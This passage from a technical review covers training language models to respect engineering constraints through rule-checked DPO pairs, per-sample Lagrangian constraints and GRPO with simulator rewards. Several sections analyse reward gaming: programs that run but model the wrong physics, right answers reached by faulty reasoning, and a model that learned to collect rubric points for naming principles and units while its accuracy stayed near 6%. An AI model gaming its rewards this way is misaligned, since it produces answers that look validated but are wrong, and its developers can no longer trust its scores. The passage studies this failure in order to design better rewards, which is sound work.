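In engineering, Qiao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AeroTherm-GPT*, use a checker to make pairs of simulation programs for the heat shields of hypersonic vehicles. One of its rules concerns numerical stability. The program divides the material into cells of width $\Delta x$ and advances time in steps of $\Delta t$, and the Fourier number must satisfy

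$$\mathrm{Fo} = \frac{k\,\Delta t}{\rho\, c_p\, \Delta x^2} \leq \frac{1}{2}$$

where $k$ is the thermal conductivity, $\rho$ the density and $c_p$ the specific heat capacity. Take steel with a conductivity of 50 W/(m·K), a density of 7,800 kg/m³ and a heat capacity of 500 J/(kg·K). With 1 mm cells and a step of 0.1 seconds, Fo is 1.28 and the program fails the check. A step of 0.03 seconds brings Fo down to 0.38.

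The method prefers a program that passes every check to one that fails, a repaired program to its earlier version, and a less severe violation to a more severe one. A repaired program and its earlier version are identical up to the first correction, so the contributions of this shared text to the DPO gradient cancel exactly, and training concentrates on the correction and the text after it. However, a repaired program can be preferred even though it still breaks another rule.

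The complete system succeeded on 88.7% of tasks, 12.5 percentage points more than a version without the graph that orders its repairs. The complete system also retrieves documents and can repair a program up to eight times, so this result does not isolate the effect of the preference pairs.

Wrong rules produce wrong labels, and only some of these errors are easy to find automatically. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) encodes its labelling rules in Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, and tests every pair of rules that give different verdicts. For example, Z3 would find a conflict between a rule against ever welding aluminium with direct current and a rule that allows it for MIG welding. But if nobody had entered the second rule, Z3 would find no conflict and the labels would still be wrong.

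The same work ranks answers from 4 (helpful compliance) down to 0 (harmful compliance), but the DPO loss doesn't depend on the size of the gap between two answers' ranks. A pair ranked 4 over 3 has the same weight as one ranked 4 over 0.

### Rules that set the size of the update

A severity weight lets the worst violations change the model most. *Pointer-Augmented Autoregressive Generation of Patent Claims with Joint Topology and Content Decoding* (Yoo, Wu and Cao, 2026) applies one to patent claims, the numbered sentences that define what a patent protects. An independent claim stands alone, while a dependent claim refers to an earlier one and narrows it. The constraints are legal and formal, but a program can check many of them.

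The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used 8,244 patents for training and 1,311 for testing. After supervised training, the model wrote claim sets for 2,000 inventions. A program scored each set from 0 to 4.5 by comparing it with the granted claims, and the team used the scores to build 5,417 preference pairs. The rejected answers contain the model's own mistakes, but the team sampled them only once, before preference training, so the pairs don't include faults that appear later.

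The method multiplies each pair's DPO loss by

$$\omega(y_l) = 1 - \frac{s(y_l)}{4.5}$$

where $s(y_l)$ is the rejected answer's score. Two invented failures show the effect. One claim set is complete except for a missing semicolon, and the other stops after the first of 14 claims. The update factor in the table is what multiplies the gradient at the first step, $0.5\,\beta\,\omega$, with the paper's $\beta$ of 0.1.

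| | Missing semicolon | Stops after one claim |
|---|---|---|
| Number of claims (max 1.5) | 1.50 | 0.11 |
| Structure (max 1.0) | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| References to earlier terms (max 1.0) | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Length (max 0.5) | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Shared words (max 0.5) | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Total score | 3.70 | 1.40 |
| Weight $\omega$ | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Update factor | 0.009 | 0.034 |

Plain DPO would give both pairs a factor of 0.05. With the weight, the truncated answer changes the model nearly four times as much as the missing semicolon does. Both updates are smaller than in plain DPO, so a fair test has to separate the effect of severity from the effect of step size.

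Yoo and colleagues ran such a test. They counted an output as valid if it was complete and every dependent claim referred to an existing earlier claim. The violation rate was 68.4% after plain DPO, 28.6% with a uniform weight that matched the average size of the severity-weighted updates, and 15.8% with the severity weights. Smaller updates account for about three quarters of the improvement, and severity for the remaining 12.8 points. That remainder is too large to be explained by which patents were in the test set, but it could partly reflect variation between training runs, because each figure comes from a single run. The comparison also leaves out the model before preference training, so it doesn't show whether plain DPO caused the high violation rate or merely failed to lower it. However, overlap with the real claims (BLEU) fell from 27.1 to 4.1, which suggests that plain DPO did damage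 the model's text quality.

The weight is only as reliable as the score it is based on. Granted claims get 85.5% of the maximum when the program compares them with themselves, largely because it misses terms that a patent introduces implicitly. By subtraction, they earn about 0.42 out of 1 for references to earlier terms, while the trained model earns 0.48. The model's higher score can't mean that its claims are legally sounder. The expert ratings are more persuasive. Two patent specialists rated 200 outputs, and the trained model averaged 4.21 out of 5 for structure, compared with 3.62 for an SFT model of the same size.

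An engineering version would need a scale for severity. The excess over a limit is easy to compute but can be misleading. For example, 510 amperes in a process limited to 500 is a small excess, while using direct current instead of alternating current is an error with no excess to measure. Somebody would have to decide how severe such errors are relative to each other.

DPO's loss depends only on the difference in $g$ between the two answers, which is another weakness that labels and weights don't fix. Suppose training lowers $g$ to −2 for the preferred answer and −5 for the rejected one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.55, even though the preferred answer has become about seven times less probable. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair, which nobody has checked. A constraint can prevent this by setting a minimum probability for the preferred answer.

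### Rules as conditions on the optimisation

A constrained method minimises one quantity subject to a limit on another. Suppose a welding engineer would like a heat input $x$ of 3.0 kJ/mm because it deposits metal quickly, and measures the loss as $(x-3)^2$. The qualified procedure allows at most 2.0 kJ/mm. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which is zero or positive, puts a price on exceeding the limit:

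$$L(x, \lambda) = (x - 3)^2 + \lambda\,(x - 2)$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the derivative with respect to $x$ is $2(x-3) + \lambda$. Setting it to zero gives the best heat input, $x = 3 - \lambda/2$.

| $\lambda$ | Best heat input (kJ/mm) | Excess over the limit | Loss $(x-3)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 4 |

A multiplier of 1 is too small and leaves a violation. A multiplier of 4 is too large and pushes the heat input far below the limit, which quadruples the loss without improving compliance. Only a multiplier of 2 meets the limit exactly. This multiplier also gives the rate at which the loss would fall if the limit were raised, about 2 per unit. Raising the limit by 0.1, for example, would lower the loss from 1 to 0.81.

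With a fixed penalty, the developer chooses the value of $\lambda$ in this formula in advance. An adaptive method finds the value during training. After each minimisation, it multiplies the excess by a step size and adds the result to $\lambda$, setting $\lambda$ to zero if it would become negative. With a step size of 1, $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, while the heat input falls from 3.0 to 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125. With a step size of 4, $\lambda$ alternates between 0 and 4 indefinitely.

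### Limits on the average and limits on every sample

A model can meet a limit on the average while individual outputs far exceed it. Suppose a model writes four welding procedures with heat inputs of 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 3.6 kJ/mm. Their average is 1.875, below the limit of 2.0, but the fourth procedure exceeds the limit by 80%. The average excess is negative, so a single shared multiplier stays at zero and training does not penalize the violation. Tightening the average limit to 1.5 may not help, because the model could meet it by lowering the first three heat inputs to 0.7 and leaving the fourth unchanged.

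When every sample has its own limit, each procedure has its own multiplier. After one update with a step size of 1, the first three multipliers are still zero and the fourth is 1.6, so the next training step concentrates on the procedure that fails.

In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) compared such limits with average limits and fixed penalties on three tasks. They trained Llama-7B to refuse harmful requests, two models with about a billion parameters to decide when to call a software tool, and ModernBERT, a text encoder, to rank search results. None of the tasks involves a scientific or engineering rule, so the study is evidence only about the optimisation method.

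Their constraints apply to the model's own probabilities and scores, so they have usable gradients. For example, the model must assign at least a certain probability to a stored refusal for every harmful prompt in the training data. A welding version could require a minimum probability for a stored answer that recommends alternating current. The model could still break the rule when it writes its own text, because the remaining probability could go to answers that violate it.

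The loss surface of a language model is also far more irregular than $(x-3)^2$, and the simple Lagrangian can fail on it. The team therefore uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared term. In effect, the weight on sample $i$'s constraint becomes

$$\max\big(0,\; \lambda_i + 2\alpha\,(\ell_i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the constrained quantity, $\varepsilon$ its limit and $\alpha$ a positive constant. The multiplier builds up over repeated violations, while the second part responds at once to the current one.

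The difference between the three approaches is clearest in the ranking task, where the model should rank the relevant passage above nine others and otherwise favour short passages. Positive numbers in the last two columns are violations. Penalty settings cannot be compared with constraint settings because they are on different scales.

| Method and setting | Relevant passage in top three | Mean length of top three (tokens) | Mean constraint value | Mean of the worst 5% |
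|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for relevance only | 90.6% | 73.6 | | |
| Fixed penalty, 0.1 | 54.7% | 43.5 | −74 | 224 |
| Fixed penalty, 1 | 78.2% | 62.2 | −162 | 112 |
| Fixed penalty, 10 | 81.3% | 71.5 | −185 | 21 |
| Average constraint, 50 | 61.6% | 44.8 | −59 | 112 |
| Average constraint, 100 | 81.2% | 64.2 | −155 | 145 |
| Constraint on every sample, 3 | 90.3% | 67.0 | −3.8 | 1.5 |

Under the fixed penalties and the average constraints, the mean satisfied the constraint comfortably, but the worst 5% of cases violated it by a wide margin. Tightening the average constraint from 50 to 100 made the worst cases slightly worse. With a constraint on every sample, the model kept nearly all of its relevance and still chose shorter passages.

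In the tool-calling task, a constraint on the average allowed weak performance on one type of request. Performance was measured by F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale up to 100. Under the average constraint, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 87.1 at recognising requests it could not fulfil but only 60.2 at asking for missing information. With a constraint on every sample, the scores were 79.1 and 77.2.

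The safety results are closer. The model refused none of the harmful test prompts before this training. Afterward, it refused 99.8% with a constraint on every sample and 100% with the tightest average constraint, so the individual constraints did not lower the violation rate further. They did preserve more of the model's usefulness. On harmless requests, a judge model preferred its answers to the original model's in 45.0% of comparisons, against 41.2% for the average constraint. The individual constraints may also give more consistent results. On a second set of harmful prompts, the paper reports harmless responses in 96% of cases with a spread of 2 points, compared with 78% and a spread of 30 for the average constraint.

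### What developers still have to tune

A fixed penalty has one setting, and the rule doesn't determine the right value. In the ranking task, a penalty of 0.1 was too small, and the model chose short passages that were often irrelevant. At 10, the passages were nearly as long as with no preference for brevity, yet relevance was still about nine points lower. Hounie and colleagues conclude that larger fixed penalties do not reduce large violations, although in their own results the worst cases improved from 224 to 21. Still, no fixed penalty they tried brought every sample close to the constraint.

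With adaptive multipliers, developers choose a limit instead of a penalty, which helps when a design code already states the limit. When the limit applies to a probability, they still have to experiment. In the safety task, changing the average limit from −0.32 to −0.24 log-probability per token raised the refusal rate from 39.7% to 100%.

The step size for the multipliers also needs tuning. With the simple Lagrangian, reducing it from 1 to 0.001 lowered a ranking score (maximum 1) from 0.71 to 0.49. The augmented version scored between 0.72 and 0.74 for step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1, and values of $\alpha$ from 1 to 1,000 made little difference. The multipliers add almost no computation, because each is a single number per training example.

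When every sample has a strict limit, a wrong label or conflicting requirements can make some limits impossible to meet. The multiplier for such a sample keeps growing and can distort the rest of training. To keep the multiplier bounded, the team lets each sample exceed its limit for a penalty. The size of the penalty is one more setting to choose, and if it is too low, the constraints have little effect. In the safety task, the refusal rate dropped to 21% at the lowest penalty.

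The multipliers are also tied to training examples, so they cannot enforce a constraint on a new prompt. In one experiment with a different safety data set, constraining every sample changed the model's probabilities on the training prompts but had almost no effect on those for the test prompts. The team then switched to a larger data set and kept only examples on which all annotators agreed.

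## What happens when a simulator scores the model's own outputs?

Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers instead of attaching weights or multipliers to stored examples. For engineering tasks, a simulator often does the scoring. Models trained this way have improved a great deal on tasks close to their training data and much less on others, and the results depend heavily on what the reward measures.

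### The training loop

Most of this work uses GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes several answers, usually four to eight, and the checker runs and rewards each one. The update makes answers with a positive advantage, meaning a reward above the group's average, more likely. The training program then discards the answers, and the updated model writes new ones.

Because the model writes these answers itself, their scores can change its weights, unlike the penalties in the PKG-DPO loss as printed, which are constants for stored answers. The loop also catches errors that develop during training. If the model starts to confuse millimetres per minute with millimetres per second, the mistake will show up in its sampled answers and the checker will reject it, whereas preference pairs built beforehand will not contain it.

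The feedback is coarse, however, because one score covers the whole answer. If a 600-line program has one wrong stiffness value, the update lowers the probability of all 600 lines. Training can isolate the faulty line only statistically, over many groups in which other programs share the good lines but not the bad one.

The other drawback is computation. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026) trained models to write solvers for differential equations. With 512 problems, eight programs per problem and 50 passes through the data, the models had to write 204,800 programs, all of which had to be run. Each training run took one to two days on eight Nvidia H200 processors, with 16 further processes computing rewards. These solvers run quickly, but if each took ten seconds, those 16 processes would need about a day and a half for the simulations alone.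 DPO needs no simulation once the preference pairs exist.

Xue, He and colleagues (2026) used a smaller budget in *OceanCoder*, training a model on 150 prompts with four programs each and three passes, or 1,800 programs in all. Their simulator is commercial software, and they excluded 12 of the 450 groups because they could not settle the outcomes, for example when a licence or system timeout had interrupted a run. *MDAgent2* (2026) runs the same kind of loop on molecular dynamics scripts and describes a reward model that scores both the code and the simulation's results.

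### Building models in OpenSeesPy

*Rethinking Scientific Modeling* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the loop to structural engineering. Its method, RLA-SPC, trains a model to turn a short description of a building (its use, dimensions and earthquake zone) into a program for OpenSeesPy, the Python version of a widely used structural simulator. The program, typically about 600 lines long, has to define the frame, apply the loads and compute the response.

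The data set has 10,912 samples. The first stage, SFT, uses about 3,800 examples of how to call the software, 3,100 complete building programs and 3,500 explanations of how to fix programs that crashed. The second stage, GRPO, uses the remaining 512 samples, which the team chose because their programs scored above 90 out of 100 on automatic checks. For each of these, a finite-element analysis supplies the building's fundamental period, the time it takes to sway back and forth once. Seismic codes use this period to set the earthquake forces a building must resist.

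The reward for a program $o$ is

$$R(o) = 0.05\, r_{\text{format}} + 0.25\, r_{\text{code}} + 0.70\, r_{\text{exec}}$$

The format score is 1 if the answer has the required layout. The code score measures how many of the expected kinds of command the program contains, with a deduction for undefined variables. The execution score depends on what happens when the program runs. A program that crashes gets partial credit according to how far it got, while one that finishes is scored on its period:

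| Error in the period | Execution score | Total reward, if format and code are perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 to 20% | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 20 to 40% | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| More than 40% | 0.70 | 0.79 |

Suppose the true period is 0.6 seconds and a program computes 2.4 seconds. A simple structure of mass $m$ and stiffness $k$ has a period of $2\pi\sqrt{m/k}$, so if the program has the right mass, its stiffness is 1/16 of the true value. The program still scores 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.79.

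How much harm this does depends on the rest of the group. If one of four programs is correct and the other three have badly wrong periods, the rewards are 1.00 and three times 0.79. After division by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as if the wrong programs had scored zero. But if a group has one program with a badly wrong period and three that crash and get, say, 0.40 each, the badly wrong program gets the +1.73. This is useful early in training, because a model has to write programs that run before it can write correct ones, but it also means that GRPO sometimes reinforces a program with wrong physics as strongly as a correct one.

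A program can get a perfect score and still describe the building incorrectly. If it halves both the mass and the stiffness, it computes the right period, but the building it describes would sway twice as far as the intended one under the same wind load.

The test set has 128 buildings. The table's first column gives the share of programs that ran at the first attempt. The other columns count a building as solved if at least one of five programs met the condition. A period counts as correct if it is off by no more than 30%. "All conditions" means that the program ran, got the period right and reported that the design complies. The benchmark checks for that report by searching the output for words such as "pass".

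| Model | Runs, first attempt | Runs, any of five | Period correct | All conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 7.7% → 53.1% | 17.7% → 91.4% | 2.2% → 66.7% | 0.3% → 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 11.1% → 56.3% | 19.4% → 90.3% | 2.2% → 72.8% | 0.5% → 74.5% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 11.9% → 62.2% | 22.2% → 96.7% | 2.0% → 73.8% | 0.6% → 75.0% |

These are large gains, but the last two columns are inconsistent. A program that meets all conditions must have a correct period, so the last figure can't be higher than the one before it, but it is for all three trained models. The visible discrepancy is one to two points, and the paper doesn't explain it. Even after training, 38 to 47% of first attempts did not run.

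Without special training, the best models of 2025 did much worse on the combined measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 met all conditions for 18.0% of buildings, Gemini 3 Pro Preview for 17.2% and GPT-5 for 12.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a running program for 75.2% of buildings but met all conditions for only 4.7%. Jiang and colleagues did not test newer models, so the comparison doesn't show whether a trained 7B model still beats the best general models of late 2026. The trained models also had thousands of examples of what this benchmark expects, and the general models had only a prompt.

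It is hard to tell how much each stage contributed. Jiang and colleagues report that SFT accounts for most of the improvement in producing code that runs, and that GRPO then improves compliance and the combined measure, but they give the stage-by-stage results only in charts. They do give numbers for the debugging explanations, which are part of the SFT data. CodeLlama met all conditions for 69.0% of buildings with the explanations and 56.6% without them. The 69.0% matches the full method's result, so both versions presumably went through GRPO as well. If so, the explanations added 12.4 points on the measure that GRPO is supposed to improve.

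### What the supervised stage contributes

Xue and colleagues report the two stages separately. They train Qwen3-8B to write programs for OrcaFlex, which simulates moorings, pipelines and lifting operations at sea. SFT used 12,000 checked examples. The test has 665 tasks with one attempt each, and a program completes a task only if it builds the specified OrcaFlex model, runs the required analyses and reports the right results.

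| Model | Program runs | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-6 Sol, without special training | 27.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-8B after SFT | 69.2% | 46.8% |
| After SFT and GRPO with a yes-or-no reward | 67.4% | 46.5% |
| After SFT and GRPO with a graded reward | 70.5% | 51.4% |

SFT accounts for about nine tenths of the final completion rate. GRPO adds 4.7 points, almost entirely from familiar tasks. It raised completion from 80.8 to 88.8% on test tasks that only changed the numbers in a known procedure, but from 10.7 to 11.3% on tasks that changed the structure, for example by adding a support. On tasks based on real projects and technical documents, completion rose from 1.8 to 3.5%, or about one more task out of 76.

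GRPO could not have replaced SFT here, because it learns only from differences in score within a group of programs. If every program fails, longer training does not help. Cai and colleagues give the same reason for starting with SFT. Before training, only 6% of their 3B model's programs and 17% of their 7B model's programs ran and returned valid output, and none solved a test case accurately.

A cold start can also give only the appearance of progress. In *OraclePhys*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to read a description of a steel frame and rank its storeys by how much each deforms under a sideways load. OpenSees, the simulator behind OpenSeesPy, supplied the correct answers. Applying GRPO directly to the untrained model more than doubled the reward, but on harder test frames the model still identified the most deformed storey no more often than chance.

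Even when a model starts out well, its reward can rise without a clear gain in accuracy. In another run, Li and colleagues began with a model that SFT had already taught to rank storeys. GRPO raised its reward from 0.80 to 0.93, but accuracy on taller, unseen frames rose only from 66.0% to 68.7%, a difference that chance could easily explain on 150 questions. More SFT on the simulator's answers raised accuracy to 74.7%.

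SFT's lead disappeared when the team matched the two methods' learning rates and numbers of steps, which had differed. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, both reached 76.0%. On a larger set of 1,800 fresh questions, SFT scored 66.6% and GRPO 64.0%, up from 62.2% at the start. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, SFT scored 66.2%, while GRPO fell to 43.4% and sometimes produced endless text. Part of any reported gap between SFT and reinforcement learning may therefore come from the settings, which neither the OrcaFlex study nor the building study matched.

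### Graded and yes-or-no rewards

The OrcaFlex study includes a controlled test of the reward. Both GRPO versions began with the same SFT model and used the same prompts and settings. The yes-or-no version gave 1 for a completed task and 0 for anything else. The graded version had four levels:

- 0 if the code fails basic checks
- 0.1 if the code passes them but the program does not run or deliver its files
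- 0.4 if it runs but fails an engineering check
- 1 if it passes every check

GRPO gained 4.7 points over SFT with the graded reward and nothing with the yes-or-no reward. The difference comes partly from groups in which every program fails. Suppose four failed programs score 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0. Their average is 0.225, so the two that ran, which scored 0.4 each, have advantages of +0.175. Under the yes-or-no reward, all four advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing about the task from the simulations.

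Xue and colleagues do not divide by the standard deviation, so GRPO reinforces near misses, but less strongly than success. A correct program in a group with two successes and two outright failures gets +0.5, almost three times the +0.175 for the best failures in the earlier group. With the division, the two would be nearly equal, at +1 and +0.98. RLA-SPC keeps the division, which is why it could reinforce a badly wrong building as strongly as a correct one.

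Under the graded scheme, rewards differed within only 142 of 438 groups, against 118 under the yes-or-no scheme. A gain of 24 informative groups is small for a five-point difference in results. The graded reward also changed the advantages in many of the other groups, but part of the gap could be luck, because the reported spread covers repeated tests of each trained model, not repeated training. Both schemes wasted most of their simulations on groups with equal scores. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026) avoids filling batches with such groups by drawing more prompts until every group in the batch has differing scores.

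The model also learned little from pass-or-fail verdicts used as SFT labels. Li and colleagues trained copies of one model on the same frames with different kinds of answer. Copies trained on the full ranking later found the most deformed storey 74% of the time, compared with 50% for those trained on only the largest deformation. Training only on whether the frame met its limit gave 32%, about the same as the untrained model's 30%. A frame can pass or fail for many reasons, and the verdict does not show which storey was responsible.

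Cai and colleagues use a continuous reward. Their models write programs that solve eight families of equations, including Burgers' equation and the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The reward is a product:

$$R = V \times e^{-E/0.05} \times e^{-D/2}$$

- $V$ is 1 if the program runs and returns finite numbers in the right shape, and 0 otherwise.
- $E$ is the relative error compared with a reference solution that the model never sees.
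- $D$ measures how far the solution's residual, the amount by which it fails to satisfy the equation, differs from the reference solution's residual.

If $D$ is 0, a program with a 1% error earns 0.82, one with a 5% error earns 0.37 and one with a 20% error earns 0.02. So a program that runs but gets the physics badly wrong earns almost nothing, whereas RLA-SPC would give it 0.79. They differ because the factors here are multiplied, so a high score on one can't compensate for a very low score on another.

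The comparison with a reference also prevents the model from earning a high reward with a trivial solution. A field that is zero everywhere satisfies the heat equation exactly, so a reward based only on small residuals would favour it. Its error relative to the reference is 100%, which reduces the reward to about two billionths.

After SFT on 2,048 examples and then GRPO, the models solved many more test cases from the eight families. A solution counts as successful if its error is at most 1%.

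| Model | One program succeeds | At least one of eight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0% → 63% | 0% → 84% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0% → 68% | 0% → 83% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 6% → 89% | 19% → 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, untrained on the task | 24% | 50% |

Only the 14B model learned to solve the Navier–Stokes problems. It succeeded with 62% of its programs, and the two smaller models with none.

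To isolate the value of grading, the team trained a 7B model with $V$ as the only reward, and 58% of its programs succeeded. When the reward also included accuracy, 71% succeeded. The complete reward adds a residual term, which checks the equation itself. With it, 68% succeeded, so the residual term brought no visible benefit on familiar equations. It may have helped on unseen equations, where at least one of eight programs succeeded in 57% of cases with the complete reward and 33% without the residual term. However, these are separate training runs, and the test covers only ten equations.

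### Held-out equations

The ten unseen equations appeared in neither the SFT examples nor the GRPO prompts. The averages suggest modest improvement:

| Model | One program succeeds: SFT → GRPO | At least one of eight: SFT → GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 3% → 7% | 15% → 20% |
| 7B | 4% → 11% | 28% → 57% |
| 14B | 14% → 21% | 60% → 50% |

The results for individual equations are less encouraging. The 14B model's gain comes from one equation system, the Gray–Scott equations for two reacting and diffusing chemicals, where the success rate rose from 25 to 100%. Its average success rate on the other nine equations was 12% both before and after GRPO. The 3B model's gain likewise comes from the heat equation. Both the Gray–Scott and heat equations are closely related to equations in the training set. Only the 7B model improved on a wider range, with clear gains on four equations.

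The 14B model also lost some abilities during GRPO. After SFT, at least one of its eight programs solved every test case for two-dimensional advection, in which a flow carries a quantity along. After GRPO, none did, and the same happened for two-dimensional advection with diffusion. A likely reason is that GRPO concentrates probability on the kinds of program that earned rewards in training, so the eight attempts vary less. Chance may also have contributed, since eight programs per equation is a small sample.

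### Power grids: when most constraints are easy

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?*, Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues (2026) ask models to solve optimal power flow, the problem of running a grid as cheaply as possible within its physical limits. The model reads a description of the grid and must give each generator's output and the voltage at each bus, a point where lines, generators and loads connect, without writing a program or using a solver.

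Generator outputs and voltages must stay within stated ranges, and power must balance at every bus, meaning that local generation minus local demand must equal the power flowing out through the lines. The ranges are easy to satisfy because the prompt gives them and the model can choose numbers inside them. The balance is much harder because changing one voltage changes the flows at all neighbouring buses, so ordinary solvers adjust the whole grid repeatedly until the equations hold.

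Before training, models with 8 billion and about 32 billion parameters satisfied about 55 to 60% of all constraints. They kept nearly all generators and voltages within range but balanced at most 12% of buses. The balance conditions make up about 40% of the checks, so a model can satisfy about 60% of the constraints without balancing any buses.

The team then trained the ordinary models with SFT on correct solutions. The models' answers became better formatted and numerically closer to the optimum, but on grids of 14 and 30 buses they still balanced fewer than 5% of buses. An answer can be close to the solution on average and still violate the balance at every bus, because small errors in voltage produce large errors in flow.

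GRPO went to two 8B reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The reward was 0.5 for valid format plus the share of constraints satisfied. An answer that meets every range and balances no bus therefore earns about 1.1 out of 1.5. The table shows the share of buses in balance:

| Model and grid | Before GRPO | After GRPO | After GRPO, one line disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
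| DeepSeek-R1 Llama, 14 buses | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama, 30 buses | 10.6% | 24.6% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen3, 14 buses | 7.5% | 6.3% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen3, 30 buses | 11.7% | 12.5% | 9.7% |

Only one of the four cases shows a substantial improvement. The disconnected line tests whether the model can handle a grid that differs from those in training, and performance dropped each time. Bernier and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models rely mainly on memorised patterns. SFT and GRPO ran on different models, so their results don't show which method is better for this task.

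The generous credit for easy constraints can't fully explain the failure. If all answers in a group keep within the ranges, they get the same credit, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. The scores then differ only by the number of balanced buses, which gives the model little to learn from. On the 14-bus grid, the Llama model began with about one balanced bus in every two answers, so many groups would have shown little or no difference. On the 30-bus grid, it began with about three per answer, so scores had more room to differ. But the Qwen3 model began with slightly more than that and barely improved, so frequent partial success isn't enough for a model to learn.

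The reward also gives no credit for partial progress at a bus, because it only counts the buses whose imbalance is within a tolerance. If the tolerance were 1 megawatt, cutting the imbalance at every bus from 50 to 5 megawatts would not raise the reward. A reward that fell smoothly as the imbalance grew, like the error term used by Cai and colleagues, would reflect that improvement. Nobody has tested such a reward on this task, and the models might still fail because they have to do the calculation in text.

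### Rewards that a wrong answer can earn

The most common shortcut in simulation tasks is a program that runs but simulates the wrong thing. Xue and colleagues inspected 100 programs by hand and found 48 correct. A checker that tested only whether the program ran would have accepted 22 incorrect ones. One of these was meant to simulate two lines lowering a 65-tonne load to the seabed, but it used lines 55 mm thick instead of 70 mm and little more than half as stiff as specified. The simulation finished normally, but the load touched down 0.93 seconds too early, against a tolerance of 0.01, and the peak contact force was 37% too high.

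Comparing the simulated model with the specification exposed 16 of the 22 errors. Checking the outputs as well caught the other six, in programs that built the right model but reported the wrong result, such as a force of +607 kilonewtons where the correct value was −607. But a direct comparison of raw outputs failed 13 valid programs, ten of them over labels with no physical meaning. The final checker's results matched the human inspection in all 100 cases.

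When a physics problem has a single numerical answer, a correct final number is weaker evidence of sound reasoning. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* gives a model full reward if its answer is within 5% of the simulated value and none otherwise. In one of its examples, a block and a wedge move together, and a model can treat them as one body and still get the right number. The reward then reinforces the faulty reasoning. Asking for a second quantity, such as the force between the block and the wedge, would probably expose the error.

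One response is to reward the reasoning too, but this can create new shortcuts. In *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026) compared several rewards on physics problems that include an image. They trained two small models, Gemma 4 E2B and Molmo2-O, on 2,000 problems and tested them on 1,000 others. Another language model judged the answers during training, and a judge from a different model family scored the final test.

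| Training | Gemma 4 E2B | Molmo2-O |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| SFT | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| GRPO, format only | 7.1% | 4.5% |
| GRPO, format and correct answer | 18.3% | 8.5% |
| GRPO, rubric | 17.8% | 4.9% |
| GRPO, format, correct answer and attention | 17.1% | 9.7% |

The rubric gives half its weight to the correct answer and the rest mainly to naming the right physical principle, stating the right unit and reasoning validly. It was no better than a reward for format and correct answers, and for Molmo2-O it was considerably worse, though its results varied widely between runs. The training records suggest this was because Molmo2-O learned to earn the easier points. Among its correctly formatted answers, the score for the principle rose from 0.80 to 0.90 and the score for units from 0.70 to 0.86, while correctness stayed near 0.06.

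This limits what the OrcaFlex result can support. The rubric produced differences in reward in 89% of Molmo2-O's groups, while correctness alone would have done so in only 28%. But many of the extra differences concerned principles and units, which had little to do with whether the answer was right. A model can name the right principle and unit without getting any closer to the answer, whereas each level of the OrcaFlex reward is a step that a program has to pass to reach a correct result.

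The attention reward scores how much of the model's internal attention falls on the non-white parts of the image, and it needs no labels or judge. It appeared to help Molmo2-O slightly, but replacing the non-white region with random patches gave average accuracy just as high across all the test sets, so the small gain did not come from looking at the relevant parts of the image.

The reward for correct answers also helped on problems from other collections. On university-level physics questions from the SciBench benchmark, Gemma 4 E2B's score rose from 6.0% to 21.3% and Molmo2-O's from 2.2% to 14.8%. On the physics questions in MMMU, a benchmark of college-level problems with images, Gemma 4 E2B's score rose from 11.0% to 25.5%, while Molmo2-O's stayed at about 14 to 15%.

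## Can a knowledge graph teach the reasoning too?

A simulator or an answer key scores the result, so it can reward faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right one. A knowledge graph also stores the intermediate facts, such as that a higher current raises the heat input, which widens the heat-affected zone. A checker can use a path through these facts to test a finished claim, as PKG-DPO does with its path confidence. A developer can also use the path to train the model, as a worked example for SFT, one side of a preference pair, or a list of steps that the model is rewarded for mentioning.

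Most of this work is on medicine and law, and it measures accuracy on exam-style questions rather than how often models violate constraints. The work still matters for domain constraints because some violations only become visible after several steps of reasoning.

### A medical graph as the source of rewards

Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, trained Qwen3 14B on questions built from the Unified Medical Language System, a large graph of diseases, drugs, symptoms and their relations. To make a question, a program follows a path through the graph, and a language model turns the path into a patient case with four possible answers. Each training question comes with its path and a written chain of reasoning.

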